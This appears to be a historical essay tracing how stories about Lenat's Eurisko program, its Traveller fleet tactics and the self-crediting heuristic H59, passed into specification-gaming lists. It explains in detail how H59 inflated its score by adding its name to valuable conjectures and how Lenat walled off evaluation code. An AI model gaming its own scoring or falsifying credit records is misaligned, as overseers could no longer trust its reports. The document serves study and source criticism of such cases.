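"Much the same strategy" is wrong whether or not any ships sank themselves, because most of the new ships were the opposite of the old ones in speed and armour. Drexler correctly calls the second fleet "very different".

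Sinking damaged ships could have been a sensible tactic, depending on how the rules calculated a fleet's agility. In a fleet of 90 ships, each with an agility of 6, a hit might reduce one ship's agility to 4. If the fleet's rating is that of its least agile ship, it falls to 4, and sinking the damaged ship restores it to 6. If the rating is an average, it falls only to about 5.98, and sinking a ship that may still be able to fire would be a waste.

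A player in *Eurisko and TCS*, another discussion on the *Traveller* forum, takes the first rule for granted and lists shooting "your own slowest boat" to keep fleet agility high among Lenat's tricks. He gives no source and doesn't quote the rule. His version also differs from Gladwell's, since the ship being shot is the slowest one rather than a damaged one, and the idea is Lenat's rather than the program's. His list also includes ships with no drives, which don't appear in the 1981 listing.

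Another player in that discussion says that a commander makes only two decisions in each round: the range, if their side has the initiative, and which ships to put in the battle line. This suggests that a commander could move a damaged ship out of the line instead of sinking it. Sinking it would be better only if ships behind the line still counted towards the fleet's agility. The tournament may have had a special rule that counted them, but none of these players quotes one.

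Several things in the 1983 article do fit the story. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast, so they had agility to lose. They had no armour, so many hits would have damaged them. The new rules banned repairs, so a damaged ship could not recover. A rule that rewarded agility would also help explain why Lenat's fleet changed from slow ships to fast ones, although cheaper power at the higher tech level might explain that by itself.

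One reason to doubt the story that the fleet sank its own crippled ships is that Lenat left it out of an article he finished about three months after the tournament. He wanted an example of an unrealistic loophole and chose the ships with 101 people aboard, which is a duller example. The omission isn't decisive, because he spent only a paragraph on the second fleet and may have had more examples than he needed. The tactic also played no part in that year's final, where his opponent resigned before anyone fired.

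So the story may be a true detail that Lenat added late, or it may be something Eurisko proposed or did in simulation that he later remembered as part of the tournament. He misdescribed the armour of his first fleet in the same article, which is a reason not to accept the story on his word alone. Finding the 1982 fleet wouldn't settle the matter, since a list of ships wouldn't show how they were used. A copy of that year's tournament rules would be more useful, because it could show whether the tactic was legal and whether it would have helped.

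### The threat to end the tournament

Lenat told Johnson in 1984 that the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again" and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

The story of why Lenat stopped competing has grown in retelling. In *Technology Review*, the organisers threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat even entered. One of the players in the discussion by Munn and colleagues wondered if GDW would have "barred" a human who had won twice, as though it had barred Lenat. Another wrote that when he read Drexler's book he thought he had found out why TCS tournaments stopped so soon, but Drexler says only that Lenat bowed out. Wikipedia says tournament officials "announced" that they would abolish the competition if Eurisko won again. It cites Johnson, whose article mentions no announcement and quotes only Lenat. *Note to Self* has the mildest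 version, in which the organisers ask Lenat not to take part.

The original claim is hard to reconcile with Lenat's article, because he was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he revised it in October 1982. He even joked that the program might have "arrived" when it first failed to win, which would be odd if he had just been asked to stay away. Drexler's version would resolve the conflict, because it dates the warning to 1983, after Lenat wrote the article. But Drexler gives no source for the date beyond Lenat's articles. He may have taken it from a sentence like the one in Johnson, where 1983 is the year of the tournament that Lenat was not supposed to win.

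None of these versions quotes anyone from GDW. Housman's proposals for changing the rules come from the organisers' side, but they date from February 1982, five months before the second win. Lenat is therefore the only witness, and the story makes his program look good. But he told it to a journalist within about two years, while GDW was still in business and could have contradicted him, and the directors had already changed the rules in response to his first win. Someone there probably did say something of the kind. It could have been a formal decision or an exasperated remark, since "basically asked" could describe either.

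### Who gets the credit

The first retellings include Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Johnson quotes almost the whole passage. Drexler also gives the figures, describes how Lenat culled the designs each morning, and presents the tournament as an illustration of "the power of a human/AI team".

Nick Munn then left out the percentages when he brought Drexler's passage to the mailing list in 1995. He quoted the part about the tournaments but only summarised the part about how Lenat trained the program, where the percentages appeared. In the replies, players discussed Eurisko as an opponent in its own right. One suggested that a player with enough computer time could have worked out which fleet the program was most likely to design and built another to beat it, but he didn't consider how Lenat himself might respond.

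The Krakovna list's entry and *Technology Review* describe Eurisko as winning by itself. This is ordinary shorthand, and it misleads only when nothing later corrects it, as in the list. Johnson also writes in his opening paragraphs that Eurisko "easily won" the tournament, but he adds in the next sentence that its inventor gave it some help. Gladwell's version is worse, because it says Lenat gave the program no advice and didn't steer it towards any strategy. Lenat's article contradicts this, since he supplied the starting fleet and reviewed the program's heuristics each morning.

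WIRED again describes Lenat's own work, but doesn't give the percentages. In its account, Lenat adjusted the system each morning to move it away from the ridiculous and towards the practical. It also says that Eurisko once suggested he could win by changing the rules of the game, a story missing from the early accounts. This is plausible, since Lenat had stored the rules as units and Eurisko worked by modifying units. A player in *Eurisko and TCS* suspects that the program only pointed out a gap in the rules and that Lenat thought of it as cheating. Both versions are possible, and both depend on Lenat's memory 35 years later.

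Some players go to the opposite extreme from Gladwell and give the program little or no credit. One in the same discussion thinks Lenat is more likely to have had enthusiastic help from a wargaming club than to have built a real AI. Another supposes that the program only ran battles quickly so that Lenat could improve his fleet. Neither offers evidence, and the first suggestion conflicts with Lenat's statement that nobody connected with Eurisko had ever played the game. Lenat's own 60/40 split of the credit is a rough guess, but it is the only estimate from someone who was there.

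## What did the self-crediting heuristic do, and how has that story changed?

Players can check later claims about the 1981 fleet against the ship list in GDW's magazine, but there is no such listing for the self-crediting heuristic (H59). The early evidence for H59 is about 125 words on page 90 of Lenat's 1983 article and the closing lines of Johnson's article a year later. Lenat describes the self-deleting heuristic in three sentences, also on page 90. He prints neither heuristic there, which doesn't settle whether the recovered files contain H59.

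### Lenat's paragraph on H59

Both stories come from a part of the article on "heuretics", Lenat's name for the study of heuristics, and follow the story of H12, the heuristic whose AND became an OR. Lenat writes that H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, and that its Worth soon reached 999, just below the maximum of 1000. He was excited, but when he examined H59 he couldn't see what it was doing so well. After watching it closely, he eventually found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 put its own name down "as one of the discoverers".

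A conjecture is a statement that may be true, while a concept is a kind of thing. The same article gives an example of each from Eurisko's work on Lisp. Lenat had given the program units for EQ and EQUAL, two Lisp tests for whether things are the same, without telling it how they were related. After collecting examples, Eurisko correctly conjectured that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL. It then found a concept by defining the set of things for which the two tests never disagree, which Lisp programmers already called "atoms". In Lenat's paragraph, H59 adds its name only to conjectures, though several later versions change this.

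Lenat doesn't say what subject Eurisko was working on or when this happened. The only clue to the date is "one of the first", which may mean it happened before June 1981, when he was typing in the rules of TCS. But he also writes in the article that the program had only "just now" had some success in learning new heuristics, so a later date is possible.

Lenat's examples may also show what kind of heuristic H59 was. He distinguishes three levels of discovery: concepts and conjectures in a field, heuristics for that field, and heuristics for finding heuristics. He says strange bugs can arise at the two higher levels and gives an example of each. If the examples follow the order of the levels, H59 was a heuristic for a particular field. The self-deleting heuristic clearly belongs to the highest level, because it evaluated other heuristics.

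### How a name could raise a score

The paragraph doesn't explain why H59's Worth rose when all it did was add its name to a list of discoverers. Eurisko presumably had a procedure that looked up which heuristics were credited with a valuable discovery and raised their Worth. This would have been a sensible design, since the obvious way to judge a rule of thumb is by what people or programs find when they follow it.

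The numbers in this example are invented, since Lenat doesn't give the real procedure. Suppose each heuristic starts with a Worth of 500. Whenever Eurisko makes a conjecture with a Worth of at least 800, the Worth of every heuristic named as a discoverer rises a fifth of the way from its current value to 1000. Five heuristics take turns making such conjectures and add their names only to their own. A sixth makes none, but adds its name to all of them.

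| Valuable conjectures so far | Worth of each honest heuristic | Worth of the self-crediting heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 600 | 836 |
| 10 | 680 | 946 |
| 30 | 869 | 999 |

After 30 conjectures, each of the five heuristics that produced them has earned credit six times, and the sixth has received false credit 30 times. Each false credit is worth little, but the sixth heuristic gets ahead because it receives a share of the credit for every conjecture.

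The example understates H59's advantage over heuristics that made their own conjectures, because nothing in it lowers a heuristic's Worth. A real procedure would probably also have penalised heuristics for bad conjectures. The other heuristics would sometimes have been wrong, because they had to make a conjecture before anyone knew how good it was. H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, so its name never appeared on a failure. Its record would have looked perfect under almost any method that judged heuristics by their listed discoveries.

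This also explains why Eurisko didn't catch H59 the way it had caught the faulty version of H12. The program's records had exposed that version, but with H59 the records themselves were wrong. Lenat found the problem only because the heuristic seemed so good that he wanted to know how it worked. If it had added its name to only every fifth valuable conjecture, it would have reached 869 in the example, the same as the legitimate heuristics, and he might never have looked.

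Lenat doesn't describe how H59 arose, but it may have had a simple origin. When a heuristic makes a conjecture, something has to form the conjecture and something has to record who formed it. Eurisko kept the parts of a heuristic in separate slots and made new units by copying old ones with changes. If a copy lost the part that formed conjectures but kept a part that recorded the discoverer, it would behave much like H59. The condition about high Worth would not be unusual, since many useful heuristics direct the program toward whatever has done well. This is a guess, but it shows that H59 could have arisen without anything in the program aiming at a high score.

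In 1987, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that Eurisko succeeded largely because its user interpreted the results and removed bad heuristics by hand, not because the program could assign credit on its own. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, takes the same view. If H59 did reach 999 before Lenat understood it, Eurisko must have assigned some of the credit automatically. The story still mostly supports Schmidhuber, because the program gave its highest marks to a heuristic that did nothing useful, and a person had to find the mistake.

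### The repair

Lenat could easily have deleted H59, since he regularly removed heuristics he thought were wrong. But any later heuristic that did the same thing would have benefited in the same way. He writes that this "generic type of finessing" of the evaluation mechanism was particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add there. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level", where the rest of the program could not change it.

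The article's pages on Lisp show that this access was real. About half of Eurisko's own functions had units describing them, and it rewrote parts of its code by replacing EQUAL with the faster EQ. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements that made it more specialised were bugs. After discovering atoms, Eurisko began to overwrite a part of them that Lisp depends on. This could destroy the environment it ran in, and Lenat found it hard to stop once Eurisko had the ability.

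None of this shows that a heuristic ever disabled a safeguard. Lenat says the heuristics "would have access" to safeguards, which is a reason to expect trouble, but he reports no case of it. As he describes it, H59 wrote a name in a place where heuristics were allowed to write names, and didn't change any code.

For the same reason, protecting the code that awarded credit would not have been enough, because H59 could still have added its name to the list of discoverers and been rewarded. To stop this, the protected code must have controlled what could write to the list or checked the names against other evidence, such as a record of which heuristic was running when the conjecture appeared. Lenat doesn't say which he chose. He also gives no results from before and after the repair, so his brief description is the only evidence that it worked.

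Protecting the code was a small retreat from Lenat's hope that Eurisko would improve its own control loops. He probably didn't lose much by it, because Eurisko's attempts had always caused bugs.

### The self-deleting heuristic

Lenat calls his other bug "even stranger". During what he describes as a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko, a heuristic appeared which stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Luckily, he writes, this was one of the first heuristics Eurisko chose to eliminate, which solved the problem.

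The mechanism is easier to reconstruct than H59's. Eurisko could identify machine-made heuristics by their MyCreator slots. The self-deleting heuristic, which called for removing them, was machine-made too and apparently made no exception for itself, so it also qualified for removal. Once Eurisko had removed it, no remaining rule called for removing the others.

How lucky this was depends on the order of removal. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 machine-made heuristics, including this one, and Eurisko removed them one at a time in random order. This one would have had a 15% chance of being among the first three, and on average between nine and ten others would have gone before it. But Eurisko may not have chosen at random. If it started with the newest heuristics, for instance, the self-deleting one would have been near the front with little luck involved.

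Heuristics often acted by putting tasks on an agenda, so a task the self-crediting heuristic had proposed, such as removing another heuristic, could have stayed there after the self-crediting heuristic was deleted. The task would probably have moved down the list when Eurisko recalculated its rating, because the main reason for it was out of date. That may be how the problem "solved itself", but Lenat doesn't explain. At worst, the program would have been left with only the heuristics that people had typed in.

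Richard Forsyth told this story differently in a 1984 chapter, "The Expert Systems Phenomenon", which Kenyon quotes on a web page. In Forsyth's version, Eurisko "noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own", so it made a rule to delete any machine-made rule. The first rule it erased was the new rule itself.

The changes are small, but they make the story funnier. Lenat describes a rash experiment, while Forsyth describes a program that looks at the evidence, reaches a modest conclusion about itself and then acts on it too literally. In Lenat's version the heuristic was *one of* the first to go, so Eurisko may have lost a few others before it, whereas in Forsyth's it was the very first and nothing else was lost.

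Forsyth could still be right about the reason. Because the records showed who had made each heuristic, Eurisko could compare the human ones with its own, and the human ones would probably have done better. Lenat says of his early attempts to let heuristics work on each other that "time after time, the results were terrible", the same word he uses for the self-deleting heuristic's verdict. An experiment based on such a comparison would fit both accounts. The mistake would then have been to delete all the machine-made heuristics because they tended to be worse, which would have thrown out the few good ones too.

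But Forsyth gives no source in the passage for the reason, and nothing there suggests that he had seen the program run. Both he and Lenat introduce the ending with "luckily", so he was probably working from Lenat's article, or from another text or talk by Lenat. He may have learned the reason there or supplied it himself to make sense of the story. Lenat's version is safer to repeat, particularly for the order of deletion.

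Forsyth also attributes the episode to the program's "rudimentary self-consciousness", by which he means that it had rules about its own rules. It did have such rules and kept records of how they performed, but a payroll program that reports its own errors does something similar, and few people would call it self-conscious.

Later writers have mentioned the self-deleting heuristic less often than H59. Johnson doesn't mention it, and the Krakovna list has no entry for it under Eurisko's name.

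### H59 in six versions

Johnson's version of the H59 story was the first of several to differ from Lenat's. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the Krakovna list, is titled "Eurisko - authorship". The wiki on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI safety, includes H59 in its history of the program without naming it. Wikipedia includes the story in its article on reward hacking, which it treats as another name for specification gaming. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, mentions the story in half a sentence.

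| Version | What took the credit | What it claimed | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | One heuristic, H59 | Conjectures with a high Worth | A Worth of 999 |
| Johnson | One heuristic | New concepts with the highest Worth | A Worth that kept rising |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | A "game-playing agent" | "High-value items" | Points |
| LessWrong | One heuristic, among some that "resembled viruses" | Other useful heuristics | More frequent use |
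| Wikipedia | One heuristic, H59 | The accomplishments of other heuristics | The highest possible "fitness" |
| *Beyond Fixed Representations* | "Some heuristics" | Not stated | Control of the criterion that scored them |

Johnson's version is close to Lenat's. Johnson writes that Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept going up. The heuristic turned out to do nothing useful. It searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots.

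The change from "conjectures" to "concepts" may be only a change in wording. Johnson had told his readers to picture a concept as a box filled with slots, and Eurisko stored nearly everything that way. If it stored conjectures that way too, they would have been "concepts" in his sense. Johnson also names the slot, which makes the story easier to follow, and he probably got this detail from Lenat.

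Johnson leaves out the repair, so his readers never learn that Lenat had trouble preventing the behaviour or that he protected part of the code. He pairs H59 with another fault, a "mutant" heuristic that did little except trigger itself again and put the program into an infinite loop. Lenat's article describes no such heuristic on page 90, though it mentions that Eurisko recorded running times and could use them to notice when it might be in a loop.

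*Specification Gaming Examples*, Krakovna's list, cites Johnson's article but describes the incident differently. In the article, one heuristic inside Eurisko gets false credit in the program's own bookkeeping. In the list, a "game-playing agent accrues points" by inserting its name as the author of valuable things. This wording suggests that the agent is Eurisko and the points are its score in a game.

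As far as anyone knows, the story didn't involve a game. Eurisko as a whole gained nothing from H59, and lost time if it ran a useless heuristic. It wasn't mainly a game-playing program either. Lenat's abstract lists eight areas of work, and only fleet design and "games in general" are about games. He had also tried the program on Go, but admits that it never played very well.

The list makes this misunderstanding more likely because many of its other entries are about games. In one, an agent stays on the first floor in *Elevator Action* to kill the same enemy over and over. In another, an agent finds a bug in *Q\*bert* that gives it nearly a million points. The entry after H59 is about Eurisko's fleets, so a reader could easily conclude that Eurisko put its name on other people's ships during the tournament.

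An accurate entry could be nearly as short: "A heuristic in a discovery program raises its own score by adding its name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures." This is still a good example of specification gaming, and arguably a better one, because it makes clear what the score was for.

The LessWrong wiki describes the self-crediting heuristic, H59, correctly but places it in the middle of the Traveller story. In its version, Lenat leaves Eurisko running overnight and removes errors in the morning, some heuristics turn out to resemble viruses, and Eurisko then wins the tournament. Lenat's article describes H59 in the part on heuretics, not in its long account of Traveller, and doesn't connect it with the fleets. The article gives no date for H59, so it could have appeared during the work on Traveller, but there is no evidence that it did.

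In the wiki's version, the heuristic also credits itself with creating other *heuristics*, where Lenat has conjectures. This would make H59 look like a source of new rules, which is more impressive. It also fits poorly with Lenat's two examples from two levels. If the examples are in the same order as the levels, a heuristic that seemed to produce heuristics would belong at the same level as the self-deleting one. The wiki's explanation that false credit would cause the program to use the heuristic more often is better supported. Lenat's paragraph mentions only the high Worth, but Worth did affect which heuristics ran first.

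Wikipedia's account is the most faithful of the later ones. It keeps the name H59, the single heuristic and the repair, and its phrase "partial credit" fits a heuristic that listed itself as one discoverer among several. It gets two small details wrong. H59 had *nearly* the highest possible Worth. The article's date of "around 1983" is when Lenat published the story, but he had finished revising his text by October 1982, so the event must have been earlier. Wikipedia also defines reward hacking as something that happens to AI systems trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Eurisko wasn't trained that way, so the example doesn't quite fit the definition.

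*Beyond Fixed Representations* describes Eurisko as an early step towards a program that could extend its own way of evaluating things. It says some heuristics behaved "parasitically" and captured the criterion that scored them. The plural isn't necessarily wrong. Lenat describes only one case, but he wrote of a "generic type" of behaviour and may have seen others. "Captured" is more doubtful. In his account, H59 gave a working procedure false information about who had discovered conjectures. It didn't change how Eurisko valued the conjectures or rewarded their discoverers.

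### Cheats, parasites and viruses

Most of these versions make H59 sound as though it wanted something. Johnson ends his article by calling it a heuristic that, "in effect, had learned how to cheat". He signals with "in effect" that he doesn't mean this literally, but "learned" is misleading even as a figure of speech. Neither Johnson nor Lenat reports that H59 got better at claiming credit. Its score went up, but as far as either of them describes it, the rule didn't change.

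The closest Lenat came to "cheat" on page 90 was "finessing", which suggests some cleverness, and he readily wrote about Eurisko as if it were a person. He said the self-deleting heuristic came from a "daring" experiment that the program was conducting, and that Eurisko then "chose" what to delete. When a change to EQUAL unexpectedly made the test run faster, he joked that this surprised him but not Eurisko. (The change had exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp, which was then fixed.) So later writers didn't invent this tone, but they had less reason than Lenat to expect readers to know how the program worked.

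Wikipedia and *Beyond Fixed Representations* both use the word "parasitic", which suits H59 fairly well because the heuristic took credit for others' work, and a parasite needs no plan to benefit from others. "Virus" fits less well, since a virus copies itself and H59 copied only its name. That word would better suit Johnson's looping heuristic, which kept causing itself to run. Lenat's paragraph uses neither word, but he compares the program's changes to mutations elsewhere in the article, so readers could easily have come up with such words themselves.

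The word "falsely" in the Krakovna list's entry is accurate in the sense that H59 hadn't made the discoveries, but combining it with "agent" suggests a lie. To lie about its work, H59 would have needed some way of representing what others would believe, and nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it had one. Its condition was that a new conjecture had a high Worth, and its action was to add its own name. It didn't need to refer to its own Worth, which could rise as a side effect of a procedure Lenat had written for heuristics that were credited correctly.

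Lenat and Johnson both call H59 a bug, though Lenat puts the word in quotation marks, perhaps because the heuristic and the procedure that rewarded it both worked as written. The flaw was the assumption that a heuristic named as a discoverer had discovered something.

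## How did the stories get from Lenat's articles into lists of specification gaming?

The Krakovna list has two entries on Eurisko, which reached it by different routes. The story of the self-crediting heuristic (H59) passed through at least four people. Johnson got it from Lenat, Stuart Armstrong copied Johnson's account into a LessWrong post, and Catherine Olsson and Victoria Krakovna apparently got it from that post. The list credits the fleet story only to Haym Hirsh, a computer scientist, without giving his source. Neither entry links to Lenat's own article.

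### Drexler and the *Traveller* players

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought the story of Eurisko's fleets to readers who were unlikely to read an artificial intelligence journal. Drexler worked from Lenat's articles and quoted the sentence saying that nobody connected with the program had played the game before. His chapter is about thinking machines, and he treats Eurisko as an encouraging example, not a warning. The passage that *Traveller* players copied from the book describes a "strange-looking" fleet that the other contestants laughed at and then lost to, but it doesn't mention loopholes.

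Nick Munn found this passage in June 1995 while reading about nanotechnology, and asked a *Traveller* mailing list whether GDW's magazine had ever published the winning designs. Two players thought it hadn't. One of them, Derek Wildstar, owned every issue since the fourth and complained that GDW had done players a disservice. But Mark Clark had found the fleet in issue 10, and he gave the page numbers in the list's next digest. Wildstar must have owned issue 10, but he had little reason to connect the fleet with Drexler's story, because the magazine didn't mention a computer.

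The players traced a retelling back to a 1981 source within days, mainly because one of them had kept his magazines. The Krakovna list doesn't cite that source, though it would have been enough to correct the claim that the ships were defenceless.

Many LessWrong readers first heard of Eurisko from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who discussed it in the 2000s as an example of a self-improving program. But neither entry in the list credits him.

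### Armstrong's post

Armstrong's post, *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, is a short collection from the mid-2010s. It includes a program that paused *Tetris* so it would never lose, and a soccer robot that stayed beside the ball and vibrated because it got a reward for every touch. Under the heading "Algorithms claiming credit in Eurisko", Armstrong repeats Johnson's account of H59 almost word for word, including the MyCreator slots.

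Armstrong's post preserved Johnson's story well. Its heading is slightly inaccurate, because the extract begins with Johnson's other faulty heuristic, which kept triggering itself but did not assign itself credit. The extract also ends just before Johnson's remark that the heuristic had in effect learned to cheat. The post can't be the origin of the "game-playing agent" that gains "points" in the Krakovna list, because it mentions neither a game-playing agent nor points.

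The comments below the post are the closest thing to a review in this chain. One reader noticed that the link to Johnson's article was broken and supplied the new address, and the post was updated. Another went through the examples and objected to two. In the first, computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* had appeared with absurdly powerful weapons. The reader traced this to a networking bug, which one of the game's programmers had explained, and found no sign that the ships had learned anything. The reader objected to the second as a case of biased data. "The rest check out", the reader concluded, without saying how they had checked the Eurisko example. It would have passed even if they had only compared the extract with Johnson's article.

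Readers were more suspicious of another old story, about a neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather. Several asked for a source and wondered if it was an urban legend, and one traced a version to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Nobody in the thread asked such questions about Eurisko, perhaps because Armstrong had provided a link.

One commenter added another Eurisko story. In it, Lenat would leave the program running at night and find in the morning that it had shut itself off, because it kept creating a heuristic that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong. He had to prevent this with code that the program couldn't access. The commenter gave no source. The story could come from a talk by Lenat, but it looks more like a mixture of the two stories on page 90 of his article. The protected code matches his repair after H59, and the shutdown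 heuristic resembles the self-deleting one. Neither of the list's two entries includes the commenter's story.

### How the Krakovna list works

Krakovna (2018) announced the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April. She had merged several people's existing collections into one "master list" for AI safety research and discussion. She thanked Olsson, Gwern Branwen and Alex Irpan, and later said that much of the credit belonged to Branwen, whose website had supplied many of the entries. In a follow-up post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, Armstrong added a note sending readers to the list that "Vika" (Krakovna) was now maintaining.

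The list is a spreadsheet with a public form for suggesting new examples. In the edition that *Specification Gaming Examples* preserves, each entry has eight fields. Two are the title and the description. The Eurisko entries fill in the other six like this:

| Field | Self-crediting heuristic | Fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Video / Image | empty | empty |
| Authors | Johnson, 1984 | Lenat, 1983 |
| Original source | Johnson's article | Johnson's article |
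| Original source link | Johnson's article | Johnson's article |
| Source / Credit | Catherine Olsson / Stuart Armstrong | Haym Hirsh |
| Source link | Armstrong's post | empty |

A copying error in the spreadsheet may explain why Lenat's name is paired with Johnson's article. The entries are next to each other, and their titles and links are identical, including the capitalization. Hirsh may have correctly supplied "Lenat, 1983", and somebody may then have copied the missing title and link from the row above.

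The "Original source" field matters most for reliability, and for H59 it wrongly names Johnson's article, which came out a year after Lenat's. Armstrong had also traced the story back only as far as Johnson. The list's sourcing is usually better. At least eleven of its entries credit a 2018 survey of surprising results in digital evolution, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, and also name the original papers.

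The list's standard for evidence is low, which is reasonable for a list that aims to be comprehensive. Original sources include journal articles, a bug report, a YouTube video and a tweet from someone whose robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back. Several entries are credited to an "anonymous form submission". The list has no field for who checked an entry or when, and Krakovna's announcement doesn't describe any checking. She may well read the sources before adding an example, but anyone who had compared the entry on the fleets with the article it links to would have noticed that Johnson's ships were heavily armoured.

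Entries are sometimes corrected. One describes an agent that exploited a flaw to make a key reappear in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone later added a note in brackets that this might be an intended feature of the game, with a link to the discussion. A similar one-sentence note would fix either Eurisko entry.

The Eurisko entries aren't the only ones that differ from their sources. Armstrong's post and the list both include a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and not penalised for moving away. In Armstrong's version it rode in "tiny circles" near its starting point, and in the list it circles the goal. In a passage quoted by Wikipedia, the researchers wrote that it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Neither mistake affects the lesson, which is probably why they have lasted, and the same is true of the mistake about the armour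 on Lenat's ships.

The list reached a wide audience in November 2018, when the popular blog kottke.org recommended it in *How AI Agents Cheat*. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* reports that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. Hirsh's entry has no date but may have been one of them. A reviewer on LessWrong valued such a record "insofar as it's accurate" and thought the list might one day become a wiki page that others could edit. Open editing hasn't corrected the error on Wikipedia, however, which still describes the fleet as "lightly armored".

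Krakovna uses the list mainly as a body of evidence, so a mistake in one entry does little to weaken her argument. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing more than 70 examples along with cases from human systems. The two Eurisko entries are less than 3% of that total. Their accuracy matters more to someone who repeats a single entry as history.

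### Eurisko is missing from DeepMind's article

The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind is the best-known introduction to specification gaming. It links to the list but doesn't mention Eurisko. The cases it discusses in detail are much newer, including a boat that goes round in circles hitting targets and a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object. Each of these comes with a moving picture, while the video field is empty for both Eurisko entries in the list, which could be why the article leaves them out. The article can't be cited in support of either story, although anyone who follows its link will find both.

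The article puts unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it to Move 37, the surprising and brilliant move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to the article, there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Lenat's fleets could go near either end, depending on whether finding gaps in a rulebook counts as part of the game.

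### What a derived dataset adds

People have also reused the list as data. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, reorganises the examples under new fields: the type of system, the intended goal, the behaviour and the "misspecified goal" that the system actually pursued. It includes chatbot failures from 2023 missing from *Specification Gaming Examples*, so it probably draws on a later edition of the list. The new fields may also come from that edition, in which case the dataset only copied the changes described here.

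The page's title is also misleading, because it refers to goal misgeneralisation while the page opens with Krakovna's explanation of specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, a system receives a correct specification during training but learns a different goal, which shows only in new situations. Specification gaming starts from a faulty specification. Krakovna's list links to a separate collection for goal misgeneralisation, and she told AI Impacts that the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence for specification gaming. Readers who rely on the page's title will count H59 as evidence for goal misgeneralisation instead of specification gaming.

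The dataset improves the H59 story in one way, by dropping the "game-playing agent" and again describing something that searches new concepts for the highest Worth and inserts its name as their author. Whoever wrote this must have gone back to Johnson or to Armstrong's extract. But the dataset attributes the behaviour to the "Eurisko algorithm" as a whole, while Johnson attributed it to a single heuristic inside Eurisko. The dataset also gives the misspecified goal as maximising the Worth of heuristics attributed to the algorithm, which doesn't match any early account, because H59's own Worth was what rose.

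The entry on the fleets still has stationary and defenceless ships. It adds that the intended goal was to win while playing within the "spirit of the game". Lenat didn't set Eurisko that goal. The game's designers might have wished for it, but a form with one box for the intended goal can't record that Lenat and the designers may have intended different things. Whoever fills in the box also has to decide whether the fleets were more like the flipped block or Move 37, which is the most debatable thing about them.

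The dataset labels both entries "Genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them all with a fitness function, and makes the next generation by randomly changing and combining the best ones. Eurisko instead worked through an agenda of tasks, and its heuristics specified which changes to try. It had no fixed fitness function, since Lenat adjusted the standing of heuristics by hand. The label is easiest to defend for the early fleets, which Eurisko changed at random, but Lenat had built the program around the idea that informed changes work better than random ones. Two of the eleven entries with this label are about Eurisko, so anyone using the dataset to study how genetic algorithms fail would start with a noticeable error.

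Other entries show how easily this kind of copying goes wrong:

- The *Montezuma's Revenge* entry has lost the note that the reappearing key might be intentional.
- In the original list, one artificial-life entry is about creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. The dataset keeps the title and author but describes a different experiment, in which creatures ate their own young.
- The *Elite Dangerous* weapons are still there, as the work of an AI that exploited a bug, although a reader had explained the mistake under Armstrong's post.

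So a correction to the list wouldn't necessarily reach the datasets that people have already made from it.

### How many sources are there?

Every known version of the H59 story goes back to one witness, Lenat, through either his 1983 article or his conversations with Johnson. Armstrong's post, the Krakovna list and the dataset all depend on the same paragraph by Johnson, so they don't independently confirm the story.

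The passage on H59 in Wikipedia's article on reward hacking is better sourced. It cites Lenat's article directly, along with a 2017 paper by Peter Vamplew and colleagues on aligning AI with human values. This explains why it includes the name H59 and the repair, which Johnson leaves out. Vamplew also contributed an example to the Krakovna list, about a robot he had trained to follow a line. If he knew the story from Lenat's article, at least one contributor could have improved the Eurisko entry, but people who submit an example have no particular reason to check the others.

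The fleets have one source besides Lenat, the listing in GDW's magazine, though it vouches only for the ships and the win.

The new wordings can mostly be placed at one link in the chain, or between two:

| Wording | Where it probably entered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "game-playing agent" gains "points" | Between Armstrong's post and the Krakovna list, so with Olsson or Krakovna | Armstrong's extract from Johnson has neither |
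| "Stationary and defenseless" ships | Hirsh's submission or the editing of it | Close to Gladwell's article of 2009, and contradicted by Johnson |
| "Genetic algorithm", "spirit of the game" | A later edition of the list, or the dataset | The edition in *Specification Gaming Examples* has no such fields |
| Eurisko itself inserts its name | The same | Johnson and Armstrong both describe one heuristic |
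| Officials "announced" an end to the tournament | Wikipedia | Its source, Johnson, has only Lenat's word for a private request |

None of these changes looks deliberate. Most came from shortening a story to fit a spreadsheet cell, or from filling in a cell the story had no answer for. The error about Gladwell's ships, however, began with Lenat himself, as Gladwell quoted him. Hirsh, who contributed the story in 2018, may not have known that a journalist's 1984 account disagreed with Lenat's, and even if Hirsh did know, trusting the program's inventor was understandable.

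### The list and Wikipedia in 2026

The list is still in use. LessWrong's page for Krakovna's announcement shows other posts linking to it in February, March and July 2026. An April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* and the dataset both include the Eurisko entries without correction, though the live spreadsheet may have changed since.

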